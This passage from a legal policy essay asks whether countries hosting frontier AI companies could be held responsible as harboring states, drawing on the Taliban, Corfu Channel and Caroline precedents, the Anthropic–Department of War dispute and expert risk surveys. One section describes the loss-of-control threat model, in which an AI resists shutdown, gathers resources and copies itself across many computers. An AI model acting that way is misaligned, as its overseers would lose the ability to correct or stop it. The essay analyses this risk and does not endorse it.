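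He repeated the refusal on November 19 at a summit of Asian and Pacific governments in Shenzhen, but reports of his words differ. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation." Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* has "globalist" instead of "robust." Under that wording, he could still accept strict American rules, but not international ones.

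None of these statements is the kind of refusal the fifth premise requires, because no foreign government had made a demand. The pressure came from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who urged world leaders to adopt guardrails, and from the companies themselves, which in 2026 asked their host government to help slow them down. The government declined. The Taliban, by contrast, faced a foreign state's demand in 2001 to restrain their guest.

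Rivalry with China also raises V. If the United States stopped alone, it would give up its lead as well as the companies' profits. It should therefore take a smaller threat, or none, to make it accept a halt that also bound China. Neither government has treated a joint halt as a bargain. Trump said that advocates of brakes wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot." A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering," and people in China suspected that the calls for a slowdown were meant to preserve the American lead.

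### Why value is not a defense

The inequality describes what a host is likely to do and doesn't change what it owes other countries. A government that earns a trillion dollars from a dangerous industry has the same duty to prevent harm as one that earns nothing from it, and has more money to spend on prevention. If profit were an excuse, Britain could have cited its shipyards' earnings in its defense over the *Alabama*.

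The economic value of frontier AI has some legal weight. Under the International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm, states that disagree about a hazardous activity should seek an equitable balance of interests. One factor is how the activity's social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin compare with the potential harm to other states. People in other countries also benefit from using the models. These benefits can justify letting the companies continue under strict conditions, much as the Trail Smelter tribunal let the smelter keep operating under emission controls. This argument is much weaker if the potential harm is the death of most of the people who would benefit.

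### Grades of government backing

Backing ranges from tolerance to subsidy, military contracts, part ownership and outright direction. Three of the Commission's articles on state responsibility set out when backing makes a company's conduct attributable to the state. Article 5 applies when a company exercises governmental authority that the law has given it, as a private firm might in running a prison. Article 8 applies when people in fact act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 applies to the extent that a state acknowledges and adopts private conduct as its own.

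A state that merely tolerates a company meets none of these tests and is responsible only for its own failure to prevent harm. Praising the company does not change that, because Article 11 requires more than verbal approval. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice treated the continuing occupation as Iran's own act because Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and the Iranian authorities had decided to prolong it. Trump did not adopt the future acts of a company's models when he boasted in Shenzhen that Americans had just invented superintelligence. The United States would come closer to adoption if a company's model broke into a foreign network and the government then kept the stolen data for its own use.

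Subsidizing an AI company adds little to a state's responsibility for what the company does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own unlawful support but not for the contras' abuses, because the evidence did not show that Washington controlled the operations in question. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese officials are urging state-owned enterprises to invest in computing for AI, and the current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services. By the reasoning of the Nicaragua case, paying for a company's computers would not make China responsible for everything the company did with them.

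When a company has a military contract, some uses of its model can count as the state's own conduct. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the US National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and that Anthropic engineers work inside the agency. If the agency attacks a network with Mythos, the attack is already American conduct, because the agency is part of the government. Article 8 would also attribute to the United States whatever the engineers do on the agency's instructions. It would not cover Anthropic's training of its next model, which the company does for its own reasons. Judged by military involvement, the United States backs its AI companies more than China does, since The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in China's military industry.

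Article 5 hardly applies so far, because selling the government a tool is different from exercising government powers. Cloud companies may be the first it covers. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted American officials to a possible way around the safeguards of Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's most capable model. The Cairo Review suggests that such firms could become quasi-regulators. If a statute gave them the power to cut off dangerous customers, using that power could count as the state's conduct.

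The Commission treats a company as legally separate even from a state that owns it, but the company's conduct can be attributed to the state if the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, which takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank, includes among the government's holdings about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the government veto some corporate decisions. The veto matters more for attribution than the size of the Intel stake. A government can also influence a company without owning shares. CBS News credits the White House with an instrumental role in Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, when the government was only considering a stake in the company.

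Gulf states own parts of companies that work mainly in the United States. Nairametrics reports that the Saudi state-backed company Humain invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026 and became a significant minority shareholder. The Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX took part in OpenAI's latest funding round, according to two unnamed investors cited in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). These stakes give Gulf investors a share of the profits, but they do not make Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates the host of work done in California. A minority stake alone also falls far short of the control that Article 8 requires.

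A state's direction of a company clearly satisfies Article 8, but only for the conduct the state directs. In 2026 the US government made Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5 because it believed users could bypass the safeguards. A state that orders a company to hold back a product is carrying out its duty to prevent harm. If the state instead ordered the company to do dangerous work, such as beginning a training run, that work would become the state's own.

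### Anthropic and the Department of War

A 2026 dispute showed how little control a military contract can give a government. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude for classified systems but ruled out its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February it rejected Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's request to drop those limits. On March 3 Hegseth used two statutes to bar Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

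The courts have split on the two orders. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the statute behind it did not require malice by the company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

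The government persuaded the court in Washington that Anthropic had influence over Claude that the Department of War could not accept. That argument would help the United States resist a foreign government's attempt to attribute Anthropic's conduct to it, because the argument is hard to reconcile with a claim that the state controls the company.

The dispute also weakens the idea that the companies are too valuable for their host to restrain. Anthropic estimated that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, and the government was willing to impose that loss over a contract term. The government wanted to remove two limits on the use of a model, but if it will impose such a loss on an AI company for military reasons, it could also do so for the safety of other countries.

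### The debate on nationalization

Full public ownership would go further than any of this. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, and The Cairo Review reads this as an early sign of contingency planning. In June 2026 Trump floated a partnership between the government and the AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that this put Trump close to Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, on partial public ownership. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, reports emerged the next month that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had discussed offering the government a 5 percent stake in his company. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that Trump answered "I might" when asked in the autumn whether the government could take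 stakes in the two companies.

The Cairo Review expects Washington to increase its control over the companies in stages instead of seizing them. The government would first require information about training and tests, then attach conditions to the release of some models, and then bring parts of the work into classified programs. A June 2026 executive order rejected licensing but set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government 30 days' access to a model before its release. Seizure would become a serious option only after something like a catastrophic cyberattack, a military crisis or an approach to superintelligence.

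Beijing has more power over its companies, so it has less need to own them. It can steer them through licensing, data rules, computing supplies and the party's channels inside firms. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could drive away the engineers on whom progress depends. General steering would satisfy Article 8 only if it extended to the conduct that caused the harm. If either government turned a laboratory into a state agency, the laboratory's conduct would automatically be attributed to the state, as the conduct of any state organ is.

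The same changes that strengthen the legal case for treating the host state as the wrongdoer also make it harder for a foreign government to coerce. A 5 percent government stake in OpenAI would be worth about $62.5 billion at the latest reported valuation, and the treasury would lose much of that if the government halted the company's main work. An army that depended on the company's models would have a further reason to resist. A host may be willing to sacrifice a purely private company, but that company's conduct is not attributable to the host. Attribution is easy once the state owns the laboratory, but any attempt to stop the work by force is then an attack on a government project.

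### The strikes on Gulf data centers

Governments have already bombed commercial data centers, though not to stop AI development. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, causing fires and power cuts. A third center, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterward, possibly by a nearby drone strike. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that people in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery services, and that the centers there were still not working normally on March 11. Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5.

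Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify how the centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon sells cloud services to the American military, but there is no public evidence that any army used these buildings. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on military premises. The Emirates and Bahrain thus suffered for a link between an American company and the American government that may not have involved their territory. The strikes also showed that drones can disable a data center, so a threat of physical attack on a host is credible, at least against a small state within range.

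Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may target a data center only if its present or planned use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian. Just Security points out that an attacker cannot strike a building to find out whether it is a lawful target, which was the purpose Iranian television gave for attacking. If a center serves both soldiers and civilians, the United States and Israel regard the whole building as a military objective, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must still count damage to the civilian servers when judging whether the harm is excessive.

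Moffet and Travers conclude that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. Just Security argues that they were unlawful if the centers had no military use, but that the public evidence does not allow a definite judgment. The more cautious view seems better supported, since outsiders do not know what information Iran had.

None of this applied the harboring doctrine. Neither analysis mentions Iran demanding that the Emirates or Bahrain expel Amazon, or complaining that they had failed to prevent harm by a private company. Iran claimed that the centers were helping its enemies fight. The targeting rules also apply equally to the aggressor and the victim in a war, and Just Security deliberately leaves aside whether Iran had any right to attack the two countries, which is the question the harboring doctrine addresses.

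A state that bombed a data center in peacetime to stop a training run would first have to justify using force. The bombing would itself start an armed conflict, so the state would also have to comply with the targeting rules. A center that trained only a commercial model would be a civilian object. Even if it had trained a model that an army later used, that would not make it a target, because target status depends on current or planned use. Military contracts could remove the center's protection as a civilian object. Moffet and Travers argue that states already have a duty to keep military computing physically separate from the data centers civilians depend on.

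## What is known about the companies, and whether the host can stop them

Much of al-Qaeda was in plain view, although people usually picture a secret organization that the Taliban hid in the mountains. AI companies are also only partly visible. Iranian drones could find Amazon's data centers because their locations are public, but much of what AI companies do is not. How much the host can see matters for the second premise, that the host knows of the danger, and for the third, that the host can stop it.

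### What the host has to know

The leading case on a host's knowledge concerns naval mines. On October 22, 1946, four British warships entered the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The British thought the route was safe because minesweepers had cleared it in 1944 and checked it in 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. The explosions killed 45 officers and sailors and wounded 42, according to IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016). Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (ICJ 1949), which held by eleven votes to five that Albania was responsible.

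The court never found out who had laid the mines. Britain suggested that Albania had, but offered no evidence. It also argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the court held that Britain had not proved such a serious charge. Albania lost because the court accepted Britain's last argument, that Albania must at least have known about the mines. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights, and Albania had not warned anyone.

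The court did not infer this knowledge from territorial control. It held that a state's control of its land and waters does not by itself show that it knew, or ought to have known, what others did there, and does not shift the burden of proof. Because of that control, however, a host cannot answer a complaint merely by saying that it knows nothing, and may have to explain what inquiries it has made. The host's control also prevents the victim from investigating there, so the victim may rely on circumstantial evidence if it leaves no reasonable doubt.

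There was plenty of such evidence against Albania. The country watched the channel closely, and one of its coastal batteries had fired toward British cruisers that May. After the minefield was discovered, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the mining of its waters, and it opened no inquiry. The court's experts calculated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours within sight of the coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts tested the view from a lookout post at a monastery and could see and hear a small ship sailing without lights.

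One dissenting judge, Zoričić, thought the lookouts could at most have seen ships go by, and that nothing showed they should have guessed what the ships were about to do.

The judgment is weaker authority for a general duty than its wording suggests. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) points out that Albania had conceded the principle, so the court heard no argument about it. More than 25 states treat a similar duty as binding in cyberspace, but Britain, Israel and the United States do not. The United States holds that state practice does not yet support due diligence as a general obligation, a position that suits it as the host of OpenAI and Anthropic but is hard to reconcile with its punishment of the Taliban for harboring terrorists.

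### What was public about al-Qaeda

Bin Laden announced his intentions. In February 1998, he and the Egyptian militant Ayman al-Zawahiri published a call in an Arabic newspaper in London to kill Americans anywhere in the world. Three months later, in Afghanistan, he told the American network ABC that he made no distinction between soldiers and civilians, and warned that the battle would move to American soil. *The Foundation of the New Terrorism*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, includes both statements. FFI (2003), a Norwegian collection of his interviews, includes others with CNN in March 1997 and al-Jazeera in December 1998. The American intelligence brief *Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US* (2001) cited his American television interviews as signs of what he wanted.

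His whereabouts were also fairly well known. The 9/11 Commission's later chapter, *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, describes how the CIA mapped Tarnak Farms, a walled compound of about 80 buildings near Kandahar airport, and identified the house where he most likely slept. The cruise missiles that Clinton fired in August 1998 hit camps near the town of Khost, killed 20 to 30 people and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours.

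That April, Taliban officials had told a visiting American envoy that they did not know where bin Laden was and that he was no threat to the United States. The first claim is hard to believe, because bin Laden's main residence was near the Taliban's own capital. Albania's claim of ignorance failed for a similar reason.

Al-Qaeda did hide the plot of September 11, including its targets, its date and the names of the hijackers. The Corfu judgment suggests that the Taliban could have breached a duty to prevent the attack even if they did not know these details, because Albania did not need to know which ship would hit a mine. But a training camp, unlike a minefield, can have several uses. Pakistan's military intelligence service had been training fighters for Kashmir in one of the camps that the missiles hit, so someone who knew where a camp was could still be wrong about what its recruits were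 preparing for.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

AI companies are also partly visible. They release products, publish safety reports and state their ambition to build systems that outperform people at most work, but they keep private their unreleased models, the details of their training methods and some of what their staff do with models internally. News of incidents can also come late, as it did with an intrusion involving Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people.

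Anyone can buy satellite photographs of a data center under construction and follow the work month by month. An analyst can use the cooling equipment and electrical substation to estimate how much power the site will draw, and then use that figure to estimate roughly how many chips it can run.

Suppose a site draws 1 gigawatt, and each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, needs 2 kilowatts. The site can then run at most 500,000 chips. If each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and training uses 40 percent of that capacity, 100 days of work comes to

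500,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations

These inputs are only illustrative, but a foreign government can use the method to estimate a rough ceiling on the size of a training run at that site. The method does not show whether a run is taking place, because a company can use the same chips to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments, and the building looks the same from above. A company can also divide one run among several sites. Photographs do not show what data the company uses or what the finished model will be able to do.

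Spies can see more. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical developments inside American projects. But he adds that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its progress. A breakthrough in algorithms might also take China by surprise. And if the United States increased its computing capacity and the size of its training runs in small steps, China might not find any single step alarming enough to act on.

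The host government can learn more about the companies than satellites or spies can reveal. The United States can use the incident reports that California requires and the 30 days of access to new models that companies give it voluntarily. Under the Corfu judgment, it could not answer a foreign complaint simply by saying that it did not know about a private company's work. If a model broke into a foreign network and Washington opened no inquiry, the victim could cite that failure, as Britain cited Albania's. But a huge data center in Texas would not prove that Washington knew what the company was training there, much as Zoričić objected about the passing ships.

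The two situations also differ in whether the danger is disputed. Nobody in the Corfu case doubted that mines sink ships, but a government can know every detail of a training run and still sincerely deny that it is dangerous. The United States can no longer say that nobody warned it, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown in 2026, but it can know of their warning without knowing that it is correct.

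### How openness affects the case against the host

The companies' openness makes it easier to accuse the host of neglecting its duty. They announce their aims and build in full view of satellites, so the government cannot claim not to know what they are doing. The Taliban could claim ignorance slightly more plausibly, at least about the plot.

The same openness weakens the case for force, which is lawful in self-defense only if it is necessary. An AI company has an address, executives whom a foreign state can contact, and a government that can order it to admit inspectors. A state that bombed the company without first asking for access would have trouble showing that it had no alternative. Delaney argues that a stable standoff between the United States and China would depend on verification, because each side would otherwise be tempted to break out of it first. Verification is much easier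 to arrange with a company that operates openly than with an armed group in hiding.

Inspection requires the host's consent, as the Corfu case shows. Three weeks after the explosions, Britain sent minesweepers into Albanian waters to collect evidence before anyone could remove it. Albania had objected and proposed a joint commission to decide which waters the sweep could cover. The ICJ held unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. It rejected a right to intervene to collect evidence, which it thought only the most powerful states could use. The court treated Albania's failure to do its duty and its slow replies as extenuating circumstances, but not as a justification. It still relied on the mines that the sweep had found. A foreign state that hacked an AI company to find out what it was training might likewise obtain good evidence unlawfully.

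Openness can also make force more tempting, because an attacker needs to know where to aim. The United States fired at the camps near Khost because it knew where they were and expected bin Laden to be there. A publicly known location likewise makes a data center easier to attack, but it is not a legal justification for attacking it.

### The "unwilling or unable" test

Some governments claim that a state that has suffered an armed attack by a private group may strike the group on the host's territory, without the host's consent, if the host is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), follows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in tracing this test to the law of neutrality, the body of law behind the *Alabama* claims. Under that law, if a neutral state could not or would not keep one side's forces from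 using its territory, the other side could act against them there. Britain made a similar argument about private fighters after its forces attacked Canadian rebels and their American supporters on American territory in 1837. Lord Ashburton, Britain's negotiator, complained that an American militia regiment had looked on while the rebels fired.

The test remains disputed. A survey by Deeks and Elena Chachko, which Terranova uses, lists ten states that have expressly endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Turkey. Syria, Cuba, Venezuela and Ecuador rejected it when an American-led coalition bombed the Islamic State group in Syria. Russia invoked it in 2002 over Chechen fighters in Georgia but condemned its use in Syria in 2014. Critics' main objection is that the attacking state can decide for itself whether the host has failed.

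The Taliban look more unwilling than unable. In the summer of 1998, Mullah Omar promised the head of Saudi intelligence, Prince Turki, that he would expel bin Laden, but in September he refused. He presumably thought he could keep the promise when he made it. Taliban delegates also told the American ambassador to Pakistan that their culture forbade them to expel a man who had sought sanctuary, which is a reason for not wanting to expel him.

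Terranova wants to drop "unable" from the present test, especially for emerging technologies. She is concerned with armed groups that use AI as a weapon, for example by launching a swarm of semi-autonomous drones at crowds in another country. A poor state that can barely provide broadband could not stop such a group, so under the present test its neighbors could attack its territory whenever a group there used the technology. Under her version, the victim state would first have to offer help, and could use force only if the host refused both to deal with the threat and to accept enough help to do so.

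This would protect weak states that cooperate, but it leaves a large loophole. Terranova lets the victim decide whether the help the host accepted was enough, and act alone if it thinks it wasn't. A powerful state could therefore offer to send troops, treat anything less as inadequate, and attack anyway.

Her proposal would matter little for the United States or China. Neither could plausibly claim to be too weak to restrain a company, so a complaint against either would be about whether it was willing to. The test also requires an armed attack. The proposal matters more for a small state that hosts a foreign company's data center and lacks the experts to tell what runs inside it.

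Terranova's second suggestion, which applies more widely, is that if states keep the word "unable," a state that invokes it should show that it could deal with the threat better than the host could, because force that achieves nothing cannot be self-defense. The United States would have struggled to show this in 1998. CIA officers estimated that a plan for Afghan tribesmen to seize bin Laden had a 30 to 40 percent chance of success. The agency's leaders canceled it, and the missiles the United States fired that August missed him.

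### Power, chips and licenses

A government has far better means of stopping an AI company than of stopping an armed group. Training a frontier model takes large amounts of electricity, a large number of specialized chips and a staff of civilian engineers, who will not resist with force. The host can refuse a grid connection, block chip deliveries, withdraw a permit, freeze bank accounts or obtain a court order. The company cannot move its data center, so officials can cut off the power if it defies the order.

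Al-Qaeda needed almost nothing that the Taliban could cut off. The American defense secretary, William Cohen, described its camps as built with "rope ladders," and fighters could rebuild them quickly. To close the camps for good, the Taliban would have had to disarm men who were helping them fight a civil war.

The third premise is therefore stronger for AI than it was for Afghanistan. American courts may block a particular order, as one did in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, but since the *Alabama* award a host cannot use gaps in its own law as an excuse. A company might move abroad, but it would have to leave its gigawatt of power supply behind. Delaney mentions that developers could respond to foreign attacks by moving into hardened underground centers or spreading training over many sites. Both would hamper a foreign attacker much more than the host, which can send inspectors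 inside. A foreign state could therefore rarely show that it was better able than Washington or Beijing to stop a company in their territory.

### Models that nobody can recall

This control depends on the model staying where the company trained it. A model's weights are the numbers set in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The host can order a developer to take the weights down, but it cannot delete the copies that people abroad have already made. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

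Once a model is published, foreign governments can test it themselves and learn what it can do, which satellites cannot show them. But publication also means the host can no longer withdraw the model.

Theft has the same effect on control, but without the host's agreement. Delaney suggests that people who prefer Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to a race might want developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into their projects and sabotage them without missiles. But he recognizes that a country that is behind may steal poorly protected weights. Security weak enough to reassure a rival could therefore cause the host to lose control of the model.

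Once copies of the model have spread, neither the original host nor anyone else can stop their use. Bombing the developer's data center would destroy the machines that made the model but leave the copies intact, so no attacker could meet Terranova's requirement of being better able than the host to stop the threat. Responsibility for later misuse would shift partly to the countries where people run the copies. Some of those countries would be poor and willing to cooperate, and these would have the best claim to an offer of help before any threat of force.

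The original host's later helplessness does not excuse its earlier inaction. In the Corfu case, the court accepted that if the mines had been laid on the last possible night, Albania might not have had time to notify all shipping. But Albanian lookouts had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, so Albania could have warned those ships. The host of an open-weight developer usually has months between the start of training and publication to require tests and forbid the release.

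The court faulted Albania for failing to warn the ships, not for failing to remove the mines. Similarly, a government that cannot recall a published model can still tell other governments what its tests found, so they can repair their networks before somebody uses the model against them.

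## Attacks committed and catastrophes forecast

The mines in the Corfu Channel had killed 45 men before Britain took Albania to court, and al-Qaeda had killed more than 3,000 people by the time Bush announced the harboring doctrine. No frontier AI company has caused a disaster on that scale. AI agents broke into several organizations' networks in 2026, but the main complaint against the companies is about a catastrophe that may come later. The first premise, that a private actor does grave harm abroad "or threatens to," covers both cases only because it includes threatened harm.

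### Al-Qaeda's attacks before the doctrine

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda set off truck bombs outside the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, killing 224 people, most of them Kenyans. On October 12, 2000, two of its members steered a boat full of explosives into the USS *Cole*, a destroyer refueling in the Yemeni port of Aden, and killed 17 American sailors. The hijackers of September 11, 2001, killed 2,977 people. The three operations killed 3,218 people in just over three years.

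Other states can ask a host to answer for a terrorist group's past attacks or to prevent future ones, and the two demands need different evidence. For past attacks, investigators can establish who died, who gave the orders and what the host knew at the time. The host may then have to pay compensation or surrender suspects. A demand for prevention depends on a forecast of what the group will do if the host leaves it alone.

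International law forbids armed reprisals, so a state may not bomb another merely to punish it. Negroponte's letter of October 2001 accordingly described the American strikes in Afghanistan as a way to prevent and deter further attacks. The past attacks still mattered, because Article 51 preserves self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and because a group that had struck three times was likely to strike again. A state that wanted to use force against an AI company today would have no armed attack to cite and no earlier catastrophes on which to base a forecast.

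### What people fear from advanced AI

The most discussed fear is that people will lose control of an AI system. In the usual account, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, this can happen even if the system isn't malicious. Developers give the system a goal. Whatever the goal is, a capable enough system recognizes that it can't reach it if somebody switches it off or changes the goal, and that more computing power and money would help. It therefore resists shutdown and gathers resources. People might be unable to stop it because it has copied itself to many computers, or because it already runs power grids and payment systems that can't be switched off without enormous damage. They could not learn from the mistake and try again, because they would no longer be in charge.

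Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, such as someone who uses a model to design a virus or attack a power grid. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that a design alone would be of much use. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he says that building a pathogen depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that one error ruins the whole process. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that a much smarter system could trick a human into doing the laboratory work.

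The remaining fear is that one state will dominate the others. AI Frontiers argues that a government with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons so much faster than its rivals that it might neutralize their nuclear deterrents.

The harboring argument fits loss of control best, because the private company's own system causes the harm. If a terrorist misuses a model, the company resembles a careless supplier. If a government uses AI to dominate others, the danger comes from the host state, and other states can object without a doctrine about private actors.

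### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the newest large survey of researchers, part of a series it began in 2016. It announced the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The group asked respondents how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent and the average 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

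AI Impacts published these answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024. Only about a tenth of the researchers it invited replied. Those at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names. In the 2023 round, the median was 5 percent and the average 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). By the 2024 round, the median had doubled and the average had barely changed. Individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

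A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of 24 risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 percent if governments and companies carried on as usual. Five risks stayed above 10 percent even with practical safeguards, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralization of power. But the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A severe stock-market crash would meet that definition, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

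Smaller polls show the same spread. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, others thought it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 percent of 103 researchers polled online in October 2026 found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 percent found it not at all plausible.

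Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which relies on lists that others compiled, reports estimates ranging from 99.9 percent by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01 percent by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale disaster at 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

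Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review supported by some 30 governments. The 2026 edition came out in February, before the agents' intrusions of that summer became public. It concluded that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It described experts as divided on how likely a loss of control was.

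Critics object to both the numbers and the attention they receive. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Scripps News that predictions of doom are not falsifiable, as scientific claims have to be. LeCun considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and thinks "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Other skeptics quoted there worry that doomsday talk distracts from present harms and could lead to rules that favor the largest companies.

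Surveys cannot settle this dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers optimistic about what AI can achieve, and that changing the wording can produce very different results. In the AI Impacts survey, for example, respondents expected machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

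Survey estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe show that informed people take the danger seriously, so a host government cannot dismiss it as a fantasy. But the estimates are degrees of belief about something that has never happened, whereas the attacks of September 11, 2001 had shown that al-Qaeda could kill thousands of people.

### When an attack is imminent

The standard wording for imminence comes from the dispute over Britain's 1837 raid on the *Caroline*, a steamboat that Canadian rebels were using to carry men and supplies across the Niagara River. British forces crossed the river at night, seized the boat at its American dock, set it on fire and let it drift toward the falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment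 for deliberation." He added that the force used could not be unreasonable or excessive. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the test and claimed that the raid had met it.

The *Caroline* case resembles the harboring doctrine because the boat served private fighters on the soil of a state that was not itself at war. But Webster's test is much stricter than the doctrine. It requires that a state have no other choice of means, so Britain's attack would fail the test if American officials could still have stopped the boat.

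Lawyers distinguish pre-emptive force, used against an attack that is about to begin, from preventive force, used against a more distant threat. Some hold that Article 51 rules out even pre-emption, because it permits self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Many others accept pre-emption within Webster's limits. In 2004, a panel convened by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan concluded that a state facing a distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, because allowing one state to act alone would mean allowing every state to do so.

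The development of AI does not come close to meeting Webster's test. A foreign government has a choice of means, since it can ask the host to restrain the company, and it has had years to deliberate. It also cannot say when the attack will come. In a survey that began in April 2026, respondents estimated when AI would reach the modest milestone of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. The median expert said 2030, people with a strong forecasting record said 2028 and the public said 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

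The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen concluded in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that China's AI program was "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defense as a response. Their 2024 analysis concerns competition for military and economic advantage. A project about to lose control of a superintelligence would be a harder case, but somebody would first have to show that it had reached that point.

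### Osirak and Iraq

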